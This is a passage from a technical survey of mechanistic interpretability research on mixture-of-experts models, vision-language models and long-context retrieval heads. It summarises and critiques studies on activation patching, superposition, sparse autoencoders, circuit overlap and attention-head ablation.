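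Even in dense models, researchers could not test every subset of attention heads, because a model with hundreds of heads has far too many subsets. They instead used shortcuts, such as estimating effects from derivatives, and tested the same components on many prompts. Both are harder in MoE models, because these estimates can miss a swap from one expert to another, and an expert that matters on one prompt may not run on the next.

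A search in stages can still work. In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts such as "Virginia State Route 33 is located in" and measured how strongly the models favoured "Virginia" over a false alternative, "Milan". They weakened this preference by adding noise to the vectors for the road's name. They then restored one MoE layer's output to its value from the normal run and measured how much of the preference came back. They used 128 facts per model to choose a layer and an expert, and tested their choices on another 128.

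When researchers applied activation patching to Qwen3-30B-A3B, a single expert in layer 44 accounted for 51.4% of the whole layer's recovery. The effect was specific to the fact, since inserting the same expert's contribution from a different fact did not help. In Mixtral, the expert the researchers selected did worse than the layer's other active experts, but the pair chosen by the router did better than random pairs. Activation patching therefore still works on MoE layers once it is adapted, though a single expert is not always the right unit of explanation. The researchers kept the routing fixed throughout, so they did not test what would happen if the Qwen3 expert were removed and the router could pick a replacement.

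### Do experts reduce superposition?

Routing makes experiments harder to interpret, but it might make the model easier to understand. A dense model relies on superposition to fit in more features, while an MoE layer can also separate features by handling them in different experts.

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) tested this idea in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, using toy networks small enough for them to measure superposition directly. Each network had to compress a list of 100 artificial features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. The dense network had 20 hidden dimensions, and the MoE networks divided the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts.

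The dense network used superposition, storing more than one feature per dimension. The MoE networks stored closer to one feature per dimension, and this figure fell as the number of experts rose. Features handled by different experts cannot interfere with each other if those experts never run together. The dense network reconstructed its input more accurately at every level of feature sparsity, because superposition let it store more features in total, but the gap shrank with more experts.

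A more specific finding about dense models did not carry over to MoE models. In dense toy networks, a small change in how rare or important a feature is can abruptly switch the network between ignoring the feature, giving it a dimension of its own, and storing it in superposition. When the researchers repeated this experiment with two or three features and one active expert at a time, the dense networks again changed abruptly, but most of the transitions in the MoE networks were gradual.

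Even in these simple networks, experts did not always specialise. The researchers trained 100 networks with ten experts each from standard random starting values, and 461 of the 1,000 experts represented no feature free of superposition. More experts represented at least one such feature when the researchers initially set the router to send particular features to particular experts. They caution that their networks have no attention layers, reconstruct artificial data instead of predicting text, and often use one expert per input, whereas most language models use several.

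Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) moved a step closer to real language models in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*. They trained a dense model and an MoE model with five layers each on about a billion tokens of scientific papers, code and simple stories. Both models used the same number of parameters per token. The researchers then fitted a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once, to the outputs of the third layer. It describes both models with one list of feature activations $f_i(x)$, but each model $m$ has its own direction $W_i^m$ for each feature:

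$$\hat x^m = \sum_i f_i(x)\, W_i^m.$$

If a feature's direction is long in one model and close to zero in the other, the feature belongs mainly to the first. By this measure, the two models shared 18,940 features, while 3,226 belonged mainly to the dense model and 910 to the MoE model. The crosscoder explained about 87% of the variation in the activations.

The researchers conclude that the MoE model has fewer distinctive features and that these are more specialised. The count supports the claim that there are fewer, but the evidence that they are more specialised is weak. The MoE model's distinctive features were active more often than the shared ones, whereas one might expect specialised features to be active less often. The researchers did not examine what the features respond to but recommend doing so next.

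The method also needed changes before it worked, because a standard crosscoder classified many features as shared even though their directions in the two models were unrelated. The researchers treated this as a mistake and forced some of the shared features to have the same direction in both models. But separately trained models need not use the same directions, so a feature could be shared even if its directions in the two models differ. The study also did not compare two dense models that differ only in their random starting points. Some of the 4,136 unshared features might appear in that comparison too.

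In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) looked for neurons with a single meaning in larger models. This property differs slightly from low superposition, because a feature can have its own direction and still be spread over several neurons. For each of 58 concepts, including parts of speech and types of code, they trained simple classifiers to detect the concept from the activity of 1, 2, 4 and up to 64 neurons in a layer or expert. If a classifier using one neuron does nearly as well as one using 64, that neuron tracks the concept closely.

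They tested 12 models this way. In MoE models, the best single neuron often detected a concept almost perfectly, while the dense models needed more neurons to do well. The advantage was larger in models that use a smaller fraction of their experts, such as Qwen3-30B-A3B (about 6%), than in Mixtral (25%). OLMoE-1B-7B also did better than OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same developer with a similar total parameter count. The researchers take this as strong evidence that sparse routing, not size, is the main cause.

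The comparison favours the MoE models in one respect. For each concept, the researchers kept the best score from anywhere in the model, which was the best of 1,024 experts in OLMoE (16 layers of 64) but the best of only 32 layers in OLMo-7B. A high score by luck is more likely among 1,024 attempts, especially since they tested each expert only on the tokens routed to it. The result agrees with the toy networks and is probably right about the direction of the difference, but the true difference may be smaller than the measured one.

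### What do experts specialise in?

Developers of MoE models had trouble finding subnetworks that specialize in a subject such as biology or law, although the name "expert" suggests such specialization. Mixtral's developers saw no obvious link between the topic of a text and the experts the model used to process it.

Herbst and colleagues propose that experts specialise in narrow tasks. To label an expert, they found the passages where it contributed most to the residual stream, measured by the length of $g_i E_i(x)$. They gave a language model 20 of these passages and the tokens that the expert promoted most, and asked for a one-sentence description. One OLMoE expert closes brackets in LaTeX, and another continues legal and patent documents. An expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B responds to the administrative geography of Iran.

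They then gave another language model the label and 20 passages, ten of which activated the expert, and asked which ones fit the label. They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of selected passages that were correct with the share of correct passages that were selected. Most experts scored above 0.8, where 1 is perfect.

They also wrote sentences that, according to the experts' labels, should activate particular experts, and tested 30 OLMoE experts on them. In most cases the expert ranked among the top eight contributors to the predicted word. But OLMoE runs only eight experts per layer for each token, so ranking in the top eight is not much harder than being selected at all. When the sentences had been written for a different expert, the router left the expert out 80% of the time, while an expert picked at random would be left out 87.5% of the time. The test suggests that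 the labels help predict when the router will select an expert, but it provides less evidence about what the expert then does.

In October 2026, Lasy and colleagues argued instead that each expert specialises in a collection of unrelated features, which they call superposed specialisation. This resembles ordinary superposition, except that features share experts instead of neurons. They expect this because unrelated features rarely occur together, so they can share an expert with little interference. They add that the penalty that spreads tokens across experts may also contribute, because a batch of training text with only a few topics still has to use all the experts, which splits each topic between them.

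To test the idea, they used SAEs fitted to OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b to find the 20 features that best predicted the selection of each expert. They sorted the features' descriptions into about 50 groups by meaning. If an expert handled one coherent subject, its 20 features should all fall into one group. In a late layer, each expert's features fell into an average of 10.8 groups in OLMoE and 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b, compared with about 16.6 for 20 features chosen at random. One expert, for instance, was active for both instructions to a C compiler and names of herbs and spices.

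Ruling out a single group is fairly easy, because a broad subject such as medicine could cover several of the 50. The comparison with chance is more informative. The experts were more coherent than random collections of features but still covered many subjects.

The researchers also compared their own labelling method, which shows a language model examples for each of an expert's features separately, with Herbst and colleagues' method. The new method scored 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 on OLMoE. The older method scored 0.38 and 0.31, far below the 0.8 that Herbst and colleagues had reported for most experts. On OLMoE, 19% of the older method's descriptions were so narrow that they scored zero.

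Most of this difference could come from differences between the tests. Herbst and colleagues drew their positive examples from the passages on which an expert was most active, and half of their examples were positive. Answering "active" every time would score 0.67. Lasy and colleagues used a wider range of passages and made only 15% of them positive, so the same strategy would score 0.26. They acknowledge that the scores are not comparable.

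The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. An expert could contribute most to one task and less to many others. Herbst and colleagues' method would find the main task, but a label naming only that task would score worse on the stricter test because it leaves out the others. Superposed specialisation is also compatible with the finding that individual neurons inside experts have clearer meanings, since an expert that handles both C and spices could have separate neurons for each.

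They do conflict over whether one short label can describe an expert, and the newer results are more convincing because they cover more of what the expert does. Disabling an expert based on its label could easily damage abilities that the label does not mention. Even the better descriptions are far from complete. Their F1 is about 0.5, so they often predict an expert's activity wrongly, and their quality depends on the quality of the SAE.

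The method for training sparse autoencoders needed only the usual refitting, and it worked well enough on both mixture-of-experts models to help explain a component that dense models lack.

### Removing heads and neurons

Findings about attention heads in dense models may not carry over easily to MoE models, even though the attention layers look the same in both. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Pre-training*, found a large difference between the attention layers of OLMoE-1B-7B and those of the dense model OLMo-7B. They tested both models on 906 simple associations, such as countries and their capitals, and counted how often the right answer was among the model's ten most likely tokens. They then disabled the components that contributed most to the right answers, and repeated this at many checkpoints during training.

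| Components disabled | Average fall in OLMoE (MoE) | Average fall in OLMo (dense) |
|---|---|---|
| Most important attention head | 0.06% | 16.46% |
| Ten most important attention heads | 9.44% | 50.43% |
| Most important 1% of MLP neurons | 35.47% | 96.19% |

The researchers removed ten attention heads from each model, which is about 4% of the 256 heads in OLMoE, the MoE model, but only 1% of the 1,024 in OLMo, the dense one. This difference makes the result more surprising rather than explaining it.

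Other differences between the models could explain the result. OLMoE has half as many layers and was trained on twice as many tokens, including more code and mathematics. The researchers acknowledge that the training data is a possible confounder. With only one model of each kind, nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from the experts. A fairer test would compare a dense model and an MoE model trained on the same data, as the crosscoder study did with its five-layer models.

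Wang and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that the MoE model distributes its knowledge more widely. If so, ablation is less informative. Removing one head from OLMo lowers recall by a sixth, which is a good reason to examine that head, but removing the most important head from OLMoE has almost no effect, perhaps because other heads compensate. Researchers would have to remove heads in groups, which would again require searching through combinations.

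In the same study, the most important 1% of MLP neurons overlapped by 25% on average from one checkpoint to the next in OLMoE between 100,000 and 600,000 training steps, compared with 6% in OLMo. If other MoE models behave like this, findings about which neurons matter would go out of date more slowly as developers keep training a model.

### Evidence at the largest scale

All of these comparisons between MoE and dense models used models much smaller than the largest in use. The evidence that transitions into superposition become gradual comes entirely from toy networks, and the counts of shared and unshared features come from models with five layers. The findings about removing heads come from one pair of models with about 7 billion parameters each. Lasy and colleagues tested models of up to about 20 billion parameters, and Lu and colleagues tested somewhat larger ones. The largest model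 in *RouteVerify* was gpt-oss-120b. Herbst and colleagues did not have enough computing power to include DeepSeek-V3. They reasonably expect their findings to hold for it because its routing is about as sparse as that of the models they tested, but this is still a prediction.

We do not yet know whether several well-known findings about dense models hold at that scale. Induction heads are attention heads, so they should be able to form in an MoE model. But Wang and colleagues ranked heads by how much they helped with recall and did not check which were induction heads, so their results do not show how much in-context learning a very large MoE model would lose if someone removed its induction heads. Circuits might also explain less of a behaviour in MoE models than in dense ones, because a circuit found on one set of prompts may depend on experts that other prompts do not use. Cammarata's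 preliminary claims about Kimi K3 do cover a model at the largest scale, but they concern what individual neurons respond to, not how the model combines those neurons.

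## Models that take images as well as text

Adding image input to a language model can leave its layers unchanged, unlike switching from a dense to a mixture-of-experts design. Everything researchers know about the model could therefore remain true without explaining what it does with a picture.

### Two ways to add images

The more common design connects an existing image encoder to an existing language model. LLaVA 1.5, a popular open model, works in four steps, as Neo, Ong and colleagues describe in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024):

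1. The system crops a picture to a square and cuts it into 576 patches.
2. An image encoder called CLIP, which its developers trained to give matching pictures and captions similar vectors, turns each patch into a vector.
3. A small network, the projector, converts each vector to the size of the language model's residual stream.
4. The language model receives these 576 vectors, followed by the vectors for the words of the prompt, and processes them all as if they were tokens.

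A picture $I$ and a text $T$ enter the language model as the sequence $[P(V(I));\ E(T)]$, where $V$ is the encoder, $P$ is the projector and $E$ is the usual lookup of token vectors. The image tokens do not correspond to words, so a patch of a car does not enter the model as the vector for "car" or any other token. Developers train the projector on pictures with captions or with questions and answers, and usually train the language model further at the same time.

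Chameleon and Emu3 use the other design, in which one transformer learns from text and images together from the start. A tokenizer converts each image into a sequence of codes from a fixed visual vocabulary, much as text consists of tokens from a fixed list. The transformer looks up a vector for each code and learns to predict the next token, whether text or image, so it can generate images as well as read them.

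Some models fall in between. Gemma 3 has a separate image encoder, but its developers trained the language model on images from the beginning.

The projected-encoder design should preserve more of what researchers know than joint training does, because its language model starts with weights they may already have studied. If developers freeze those weights and train only the projector, the model computes exactly what it did before on text-only prompts, and every circuit and SAE stays valid for text. This guarantee weakens if they also train the language model. A jointly trained model has no text-only predecessor, so there are no old SAEs or lists of attention heads to preserve.

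However, the guarantee doesn't cover pictures. A model can still answer text questions with the same circuit as before, but not use that circuit when the information comes from a picture.

### Does the model still process text the same way?

The evidence on the first claim is mostly about features. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) adapted a language model's SAEs to a version of the model that had since learned to read images. Adapting them only on activations at text positions left the features' directions nearly unchanged at every layer. Using only image positions changed the directions a great deal in the early layers, and they matched the originals only in later layers. So the old features largely survived for text, but the comparison did not trace how components connect those features, which a circuit also depends on.

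*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that training on images leaves text processing entirely unchanged. The researchers computed the direction that separates a model's average text representation from its average image representation, and removed it from the model's activations while the model worked on text alone. This affected performance in nine configurations of models that included Chameleon and Qwen3-VL. The models may have come to rely on something they learned from images. But removing a direction that most text activations share could also do damage by making the activations unusual.

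### The same task in words and pictures

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) tested the second claim in *Same Task, Different Circuits* by giving models the same tasks with pictures and with text. The models had to count objects, solve a sum, name the colour of an object at a given position, recall a fact about a person or landmark, and judge the mood of a scene. In the arithmetic task, a model received "56 + 14" either as text or as a picture of those characters. Each prompt had three parts: the data (the picture or its equivalent in words), the query (the question about the data), and the final token, where the model generates its answer.

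The researchers tested Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B, all of which use a separate image encoder. They used derivatives to approximate activation patching and estimate how much each attention head and MLP neuron mattered at each position. For each task, they kept the smallest set of top-ranked components, or circuit, that preserved over 80% of the model's preference for the right answer when they replaced all other activations with those from another prompt. On average, the text circuits contained 7% of components and the image circuits 15%, partly because images take up more positions.

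They measured the overlap between a text circuit $C_T$ and an image circuit $C_I$ as the number of shared components divided by the number that appear in either circuit:

$$\mathrm{overlap} = \frac{|C_T \cap C_I|}{|C_T \cup C_I|}.$$

They then rescaled the result so that zero is the overlap expected from random circuits of the same sizes. They also exchanged parts of the circuits without moving any weights. To exchange the query part, for instance, they ran the model on a picture but kept the text circuit's components active at the question's positions instead of the image circuit's.

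| Part of the prompt | Overlap between circuits | Effect of exchanging the parts |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Close to 0 | Works no better than random components |
| Query | 12% | Little loss |
| Final token | 38% | Little loss |

The text and image circuits overlapped by 18% on average. At the query tokens, where the model interprets the question, and the final tokens, where it produces the answer, the two circuits used mostly different components, but these were interchangeable. At the data tokens, the components that read a list of words were useless for reading a picture, and vice versa.

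The exchange results are more informative than the 18% figure. The overlap score is lower when circuits differ in size, even if one contains the other. For example, if an image circuit had 150 components, including all 70 in the text circuit, the score before rescaling would be 47%. The researchers also did not report how much two text circuits for the same task overlap when they come from different sets of prompts, so some of the difference between text and image circuits could come from an imprecise method.

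Nikankin and colleagues found fairly small circuits for every task they tested, which counts against a stronger form of scepticism. *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (2025) argues that multimodal models have nothing analogous to circuits, because one type of input influences the other through diffuse, entangled pathways. The tasks Nikankin and colleagues tested were simple, though, each with one picture and a one-word answer. They left out harder visual reasoning because current open models did it poorly.

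### Counting trees in a list and in a picture

One text prompt in the study was "Sequence: book tree book cup cup ball tree", followed by the question of how many times "tree" appears. A matching image prompt could show the same seven objects and ask "How many 'tree' are in the image?" The answer to both is 2.

Both occurrences of "tree" in the list start out as the same vector, while each tree in the picture covers several patches, each with its own vector. Counting tree patches wouldn't give the number of trees, since two trees might cover a dozen patches. Both prompts give the data before the question. Each position receives information only from earlier positions, so the way the model processes the words or patches can't depend on the later request to count trees.

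Information about an object in an image probably stays near the patches that show it. Neo and colleagues tested this in LLaVA 1.5 by replacing the vectors of an object's patches and their immediate neighbours, about 33 of the 576, with an average image vector. The model then gave wrong answers to 87% of the questions about the objects that it had previously answered correctly. Replacing 40 random patches had no effect, and replacing the 40 patches ranked most important by a gradient-based measure caused errors on only half the questions.

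As the patches pass through the layers, some come to resemble words. Researchers can see this with the logit lens, which applies a model's final matrix to activations from an earlier layer to find which token they most resemble. For pictures with one large object, Neo and colleagues found that 23.7% of the object's patches decoded to the correct name in each picture's best layer, which was about layer 26 of 33 on average. In a small version of Qwen2-VL, the figure was 6.5%. In our example, a few tree patches might decode as "tree", but most would not.

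The two computations start to converge at the question, where the text and image circuits have interchangeable components. *Counting Circuits* (2026) suggests when information from the picture reaches the answer. Researchers made pairs of pictures with different numbers of black dots and used activation patching to see which positions determined the model's count. Before layer 15, replacing the activations of the image tokens had a strong effect. From layer 15 on, that effect fell sharply, while the effect of replacing the activations of the last prompt token rose to a peak at layer 23. In both versions of the tree question, the model produces "2" at this last position, where the circuits share the most components.

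This route combines results from several models, and the layer numbers will differ between them. It also leaves out some paths. When Neo and colleagues stopped the last token from attending to an object's patches and their immediate neighbours in any layer, LLaVA still gave 67% of its previously correct answers, so some information must reach the last token through other positions. The general pattern resembles how text-only models recall facts, by first building up information at the subject's tokens and later moving it to the last token. This finding about text models seems to carry over to images even though the components differ.

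### Moving image representations to earlier layers

Models often do worse on a task when it uses pictures instead of text. Gemma 3 counted correctly in 89% of lists but only 73% of pictures. Pixtral was an exception, with 49% for lists and 66% for pictures. Nikankin and colleagues suspected that image tokens become similar to text too late, after the model has already moved information from them to the positions that hold the question.

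To test this, they ran a model on a picture and recorded the activations of all image tokens at a later layer. They then ran it again and inserted those activations at an earlier layer, which is called back-patching. For counting in Gemma 3, they moved activations from around layer 36 to around layer 5. Across all models and tasks, accuracy on pictures rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points, which closed about a third of the gap with text. Pixtral improved by 17.8 points at judging moods, but Qwen2-VL improved by only 0.3 at recalling facts.

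Back-patching also sends the image through some layers twice, so extra computation could explain the gains. The researchers checked this by doing the same with the text prompts, and found smaller gains in about 79% of cases. But models already scored 97–99% on some text tasks and had little room to improve, which weakens this control. The reported gains are also the best from many combinations of layers, so they may be slightly too high. Still, the models improved by 3.2 to 4.6 points on 3,000 questions from a standard benchmark, so the effect is not limited to the artificial tasks.

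### Using text-trained SAEs on images

If image tokens come to resemble text, an SAE trained on text might describe them too. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*. They connected CLIP to the language model Gemma-2-2B, froze both, and trained only the projector between them. Because the language model didn't change, its existing SAEs still matched it exactly, and any failure on image tokens had to come from the images.

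In the early layers, the SAEs reconstructed image tokens poorly and used too many features. The labels of the most active features seldom matched anything in the picture. All three measures improved with depth and levelled off at around layer 18 of 26. An engineer who used these SAEs to monitor the early layers would therefore get a misleading description of a picture, even though the SAEs worked on text at those layers.

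The result doesn't hold for every language model. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (Kravets, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the same improvement in later layers for two sizes of Gemma 2, but in Llama-3.1-8B the text-trained SAEs fitted image tokens badly at every layer. The difference could come from the language model or from the particular SAEs.

The poor fit in early layers may occur because projectors produce vectors in the wrong format for those layers. According to *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026), the meaningful image tokens that enter a language model resemble its middle-layer activations more than its input vectors. About 40% of image tokens carry little meaning. Researchers have not settled at which layer images and text start to match. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) argues that they do so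 from the first layer.

Individual features can also work on images when the SAE as a whole doesn't. *Line of Sight* (2025) cites a Golden Gate Bridge feature that Anthropic researchers found in Claude. They used an SAE trained only on text, but the feature also represents images of the bridge. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found in exploratory work on LLaVA that images and text about the same kind of object shared some of their most active features for most of the classes examined. In another preliminary experiment, *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) used features from a text-trained SAE to classify images with some success. A classifier needs only features that respond differently to different images, so its success does not show that the features' text labels are right.

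Kravets and colleagues found a way to make the old SAEs fit, which was to change how the projector learns. They kept the language model frozen and added the SAEs' reconstruction error to the usual training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}} + \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{\ell \in M} \big\lVert \mathrm{SAE}_\ell(e^\ell) - e^\ell \big\rVert_2^2 .$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy loss on the answer text, $e^\ell$ is an image token's activation at layer $\ell$, and $M$ is the set of layers where the researchers applied the extra term. With this term added, the SAEs fitted image tokens as early as the first layer in both Llama and Gemma. In the smaller Gemma model, feature labels matched the picture about three times as often as without the term.

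The training rewards a good fit, so the good fit is unsurprising, but the better labels suggest that the features also became more meaningful. Training this way slightly reduced accuracy in the smaller Gemma model and had mixed effects in the larger ones. It only helps developers who are willing to train the projector this way, and doesn't help with a model that someone else has already trained.

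### Steering what a model sees

In *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025) took steering vectors from text-only language models and added them to multimodal models built from the same language models. In one demonstration, they showed PaliGemma 2 a yellow-orange image and added a text direction for "red" to its image tokens at layer 20. As they increased the direction's strength, the model's most likely answer changed from yellow-orange to orange and then to red. The direction had kept its meaning after the model learned to read images.

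In the main experiment, they averaged a language model's activations on words related to a concept, such as counting or spatial position, and subtracted the average for other words in the same sentences. Adding this vector raised accuracy on questions about spatial relations by up to 7.3 points. The largest gain on counting was 3.3 points, and it came from SAE features instead of averages. Several other combinations had no effect or made the models slightly worse. The percentages are consistent with about 150 test questions per task, so the 3.3-point gain may be only five questions.

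Much of the improvement came from steering text tokens. In the smaller PaliGemma 2 model, the spatial vector raised accuracy by 7.3 points when Gan and colleagues added it to the text tokens, but by only 2.7 points when they added it to the image tokens. In the larger model, steering the image tokens alone lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. The vectors may mostly change how a model interprets the question. If so, these results are better evidence that the text mechanisms are still there than that they handle the image.

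Changing one object in a picture is harder. Kravets and colleagues used text SAE features to try to remove or replace an object in each of 100 pictures, editing only the image tokens at the object's location. A language model then judged whether the description of the picture had changed as intended. The table gives the number of failures with Gemma-2-2B and two image encoders.

| Image encoder and edit | Failures with usual training | Failures with the SAE term added |
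|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, remove object | 88 | 4 |
| DINOv2, replace object | 97 | 13 |
| CLIP, remove object | 67 | 78 |
| CLIP, replace object | 78 | 89 |

The extra training term made text features very effective with DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions, but it did not help with CLIP, probably because the two encoders store information in different places. The image token that most strongly activated an object's feature was on the object 93% of the time with DINOv2 and 20% with CLIP. This seems to conflict with Neo and colleagues' finding that LLaVA, which also uses CLIP, needs the tokens at an object's location, but both can be true if those tokens contain essential information while others activate the feature more strongly. Either way, whether a text-derived tool works on images depends on the image encoder as well as the language model.

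### What carries over to jointly trained models?

All of the circuit comparisons and SAE tests above used models with a separate image encoder. The results may not apply to models trained jointly on images and text, such as Chameleon. *The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu and colleagues, 2024) compared two jointly trained models, Chameleon and Emu3, with four built from existing language models. In LLaVA, image and text activations became more similar with depth, reaching a cosine similarity of about 0.5 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions). In Chameleon the similarity stayed below 0.1 throughout, and in Emu3 it fell to about zero in the last layers. The late convergence that back-patching relies on may therefore not occur in jointly trained models.

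In LLaVA, information also passed from the image to the text through many image tokens, whereas in Chameleon and Emu3 it passed mainly through one special token that marks the end of the image. In these two models, blocking text tokens from attending to that token harmed captions more than blocking their attention to all the image tokens. Neo and colleagues' account, in which later tokens take information directly from an object's patches, would be wrong for Chameleon and Emu3.

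Jointly trained models differ from the others in several ways, so it is uncertain what causes their different behavior. The ability to generate images is probably not enough to explain it, because Janus and VILA-U, two models in the comparison that generate images but started from a text-only language model, behaved like LLaVA. Models that researchers call "native" also don't all behave alike. *Architecture-Dependent Fusion Pathways in MLLMs* (2026) found signs that three others, EVE, SOLO and SAIL, combine text and images earlier than projected-encoder models do, with attention patterns that varied among the three.

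Gemma 3 provides some indirect evidence about joint training. Its language model was trained on images from the start, and Nikankin and colleagues still found separate circuits for text and images, though the parts that handle the question and the answer were interchangeable. But Gemma 3 receives its images through a separate encoder, and its image tokens were already similar to text in most layers, unlike Chameleon's. Nobody appears to have tested whether Chameleon or Emu3 also has separate text and image circuits with interchangeable parts.

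## Long inputs and the attention heads that retrieve from them

Longer texts, unlike images, give a language model more of the same kind of input. A transformer with ordinary attention can process a novel with the same weights it uses on a single sentence. Developers now sell models that accept a million tokens, but most of what researchers know about models' internals comes from prompts of a few dozen or a few hundred tokens. With longer inputs, the old tests may take too much compute to run, or the model may work differently when it has more text to search.

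### Why long inputs are expensive to analyse

In each attention head, every position compares its query with the key of every position up to and including its own. Researchers usually picture the results for a text of $n$ tokens as an $n \times n$ grid, which has a million entries for 1,000 tokens and a trillion for 1,000,000. About half the entries are always zero because no position can attend to a later one, but the number of comparisons still grows as $n^2$. Each comparison multiplies two vectors of $d$ numbers, so the computation grows as $n^2d$. Xie, Wen and colleagues (2026) try to reduce this computation in *Scaling Attention via Feature Sparsity*.

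Running a model takes much less memory than analysing it. An algorithm called FlashAttention computes the exact result one block at a time without storing the whole grid, so its memory use grows only in proportion to the length. Someone who wants to see where a head attended normally has to save the grid. According to Rosser, Redondo García and colleagues (2025), in *Stream*, this takes 20 gigabytes for one head at 100,000 tokens. Gemma 3 4B has 34 layers with eight heads each, so saving all its grids would take about 5.4 terabytes. (The paper gives a total of 3.84 terabytes, which does not match its figure for one head.)

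The compute needed for activation patching grows even faster with input length. To find out which positions matter, a researcher patches them one at a time and reruns the model for each. A text ten times as long needs ten times as many runs, and attention takes a hundred times as much compute in each run, so the total compute for attention rises about a thousandfold.

This probably explains why so little evidence comes from long inputs. Rosser and colleagues note that many recent studies leave inputs of more than 100 tokens to future work, and *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) calls interpretability at 64,000 to 128,000 tokens an open challenge.

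Rosser and colleagues propose saving only the parts of the grid that matter. Their algorithm divides the text into blocks and narrows down, step by step, which earlier blocks each block attends to most. It then looks for the fewest blocks that still let the model produce the same next two tokens. On reasoning texts of 3,000 to 10,000 tokens, this removed 97–99% of the connections. But two matching tokens are weak evidence that the remaining connections explain the model's behaviour. The pruned model also often missed facts near the end of texts longer than 8,000 tokens, even though models usually find such facts easily. The old methods still work on long inputs in principle, but applying them in full usually takes more computation than researchers have.

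### From induction heads to retrieval heads

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. This is often not enough to answer a question about a sentence 50,000 tokens back, because the answer may not follow any word in the question. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) searched for heads that can find such answers.

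They used the needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides a short statement (the needle) in a long, unrelated text and asks the model about it. One of their needles recommended eating a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best thing to do in San Francisco. A head counts as copying a token if the model writes a token from the needle while the head attends most strongly to that same token in the needle. If $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ the set that head $h$ copies, its retrieval score is

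$$\mathrm{score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}.$$

The researchers averaged this score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and needles at ten different depths. They called heads that scored above 0.1 retrieval heads, and these made up only about 3–6% of heads in models from four families. Disabling the 50 highest-scoring heads lowered every model's score on the needle test to below 50, while disabling random heads had much less effect. Without its retrieval heads, a model still wrote fluent sentences but made up the answer.

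The score does not cleanly separate retrieval heads from induction heads. Once the model has written "eating a", an induction head would attend to "sandwich" in the needle and count as copying it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge the similarity but argue that retrieval heads select information according to the context.

Retrieval heads survive several kinds of further training. Wu and colleagues compared base models with versions that developers had trained on longer texts, turned into chat assistants or, in Mixtral's case, apparently converted into a mixture-of-experts model. The heads' scores correlated above 0.8 between each base model and its descendant, and below 0.1 between model families. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) followed one model as it learned to handle longer texts. Of the top 30 retrieval heads, 24 were still in the top 30 after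 the first 20 billion tokens, and each later checkpoint shared more than 93% of its top 30 with the one before. A team that extends a model's context can therefore keep using most of its existing list of retrieval heads.

The claim that such heads exist in ordinary transformers and mostly form before long-text training still holds. Their share of all heads varies more between models than the 2024 figures suggested. Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) found in *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* that models with fewer but wider heads use a higher proportion of them for retrieval.

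### Do the same heads retrieve every time?

Wu and colleagues had already noticed that most retrieval heads work only some of the time. In a version of Llama 2 7B, 12 heads copied at least one token of the needle in every test, while weaker heads responded only to certain words and contexts. But they averaged the results of 600 tests to produce a single list of heads for each model, and later work often treated the heads on that list as the part of the model that retrieves.

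*Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the same copying test to each token separately. The needle was a random string of characters, so no model could have memorised it. At every step, the researchers recorded which heads were copying. They compared this set with the model's 20 best heads on average and with the set at the neighbouring step. Overlap is again the number of shared heads divided by the number that appear in at least one of the two sets.

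| Model | Heads copying at an average step | Heads that copied at least once | Overlap with the fixed top 20 | Overlap between neighbouring steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13 | 238 of 1,024 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10 | 149 of 672 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20 | 415 of 1,152 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Llama 2 13B | 6 | 172 of 1,600 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Phi-4-mini | 6 | 176 of 768 | 0.18 | 0.51 |

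The overlaps with the fixed list look low partly because the list is usually longer than the set of active heads. Even if all 13 active heads in Llama 3.1 8B were on the list, the overlap would be only 13/20, or 0.65. For sets of 13 and 20 heads, an overlap of 0.35 means eight or nine heads are in both. By this rough calculation, about two thirds of the heads that copy at an average step are on the fixed list. The results for the other four models are similar (63–73%).

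Lin and colleagues also tested whether the remaining heads matter. At each step they ran the model once, noted which heads were copying, disabled those heads and ran the step again. Llama 3.1 8B then failed almost every needle test. Disabling the same number of heads, on average, from the fixed list did much less damage.

This comparison favours the heads chosen at each step, because the researchers chose them after seeing them attend to the right answer. The scoring was also strict, since one wrong character in the random string counted as a complete failure. The experiment shows that a list made in advance misses heads that the model needs at particular steps, but not that the listed heads are unimportant.

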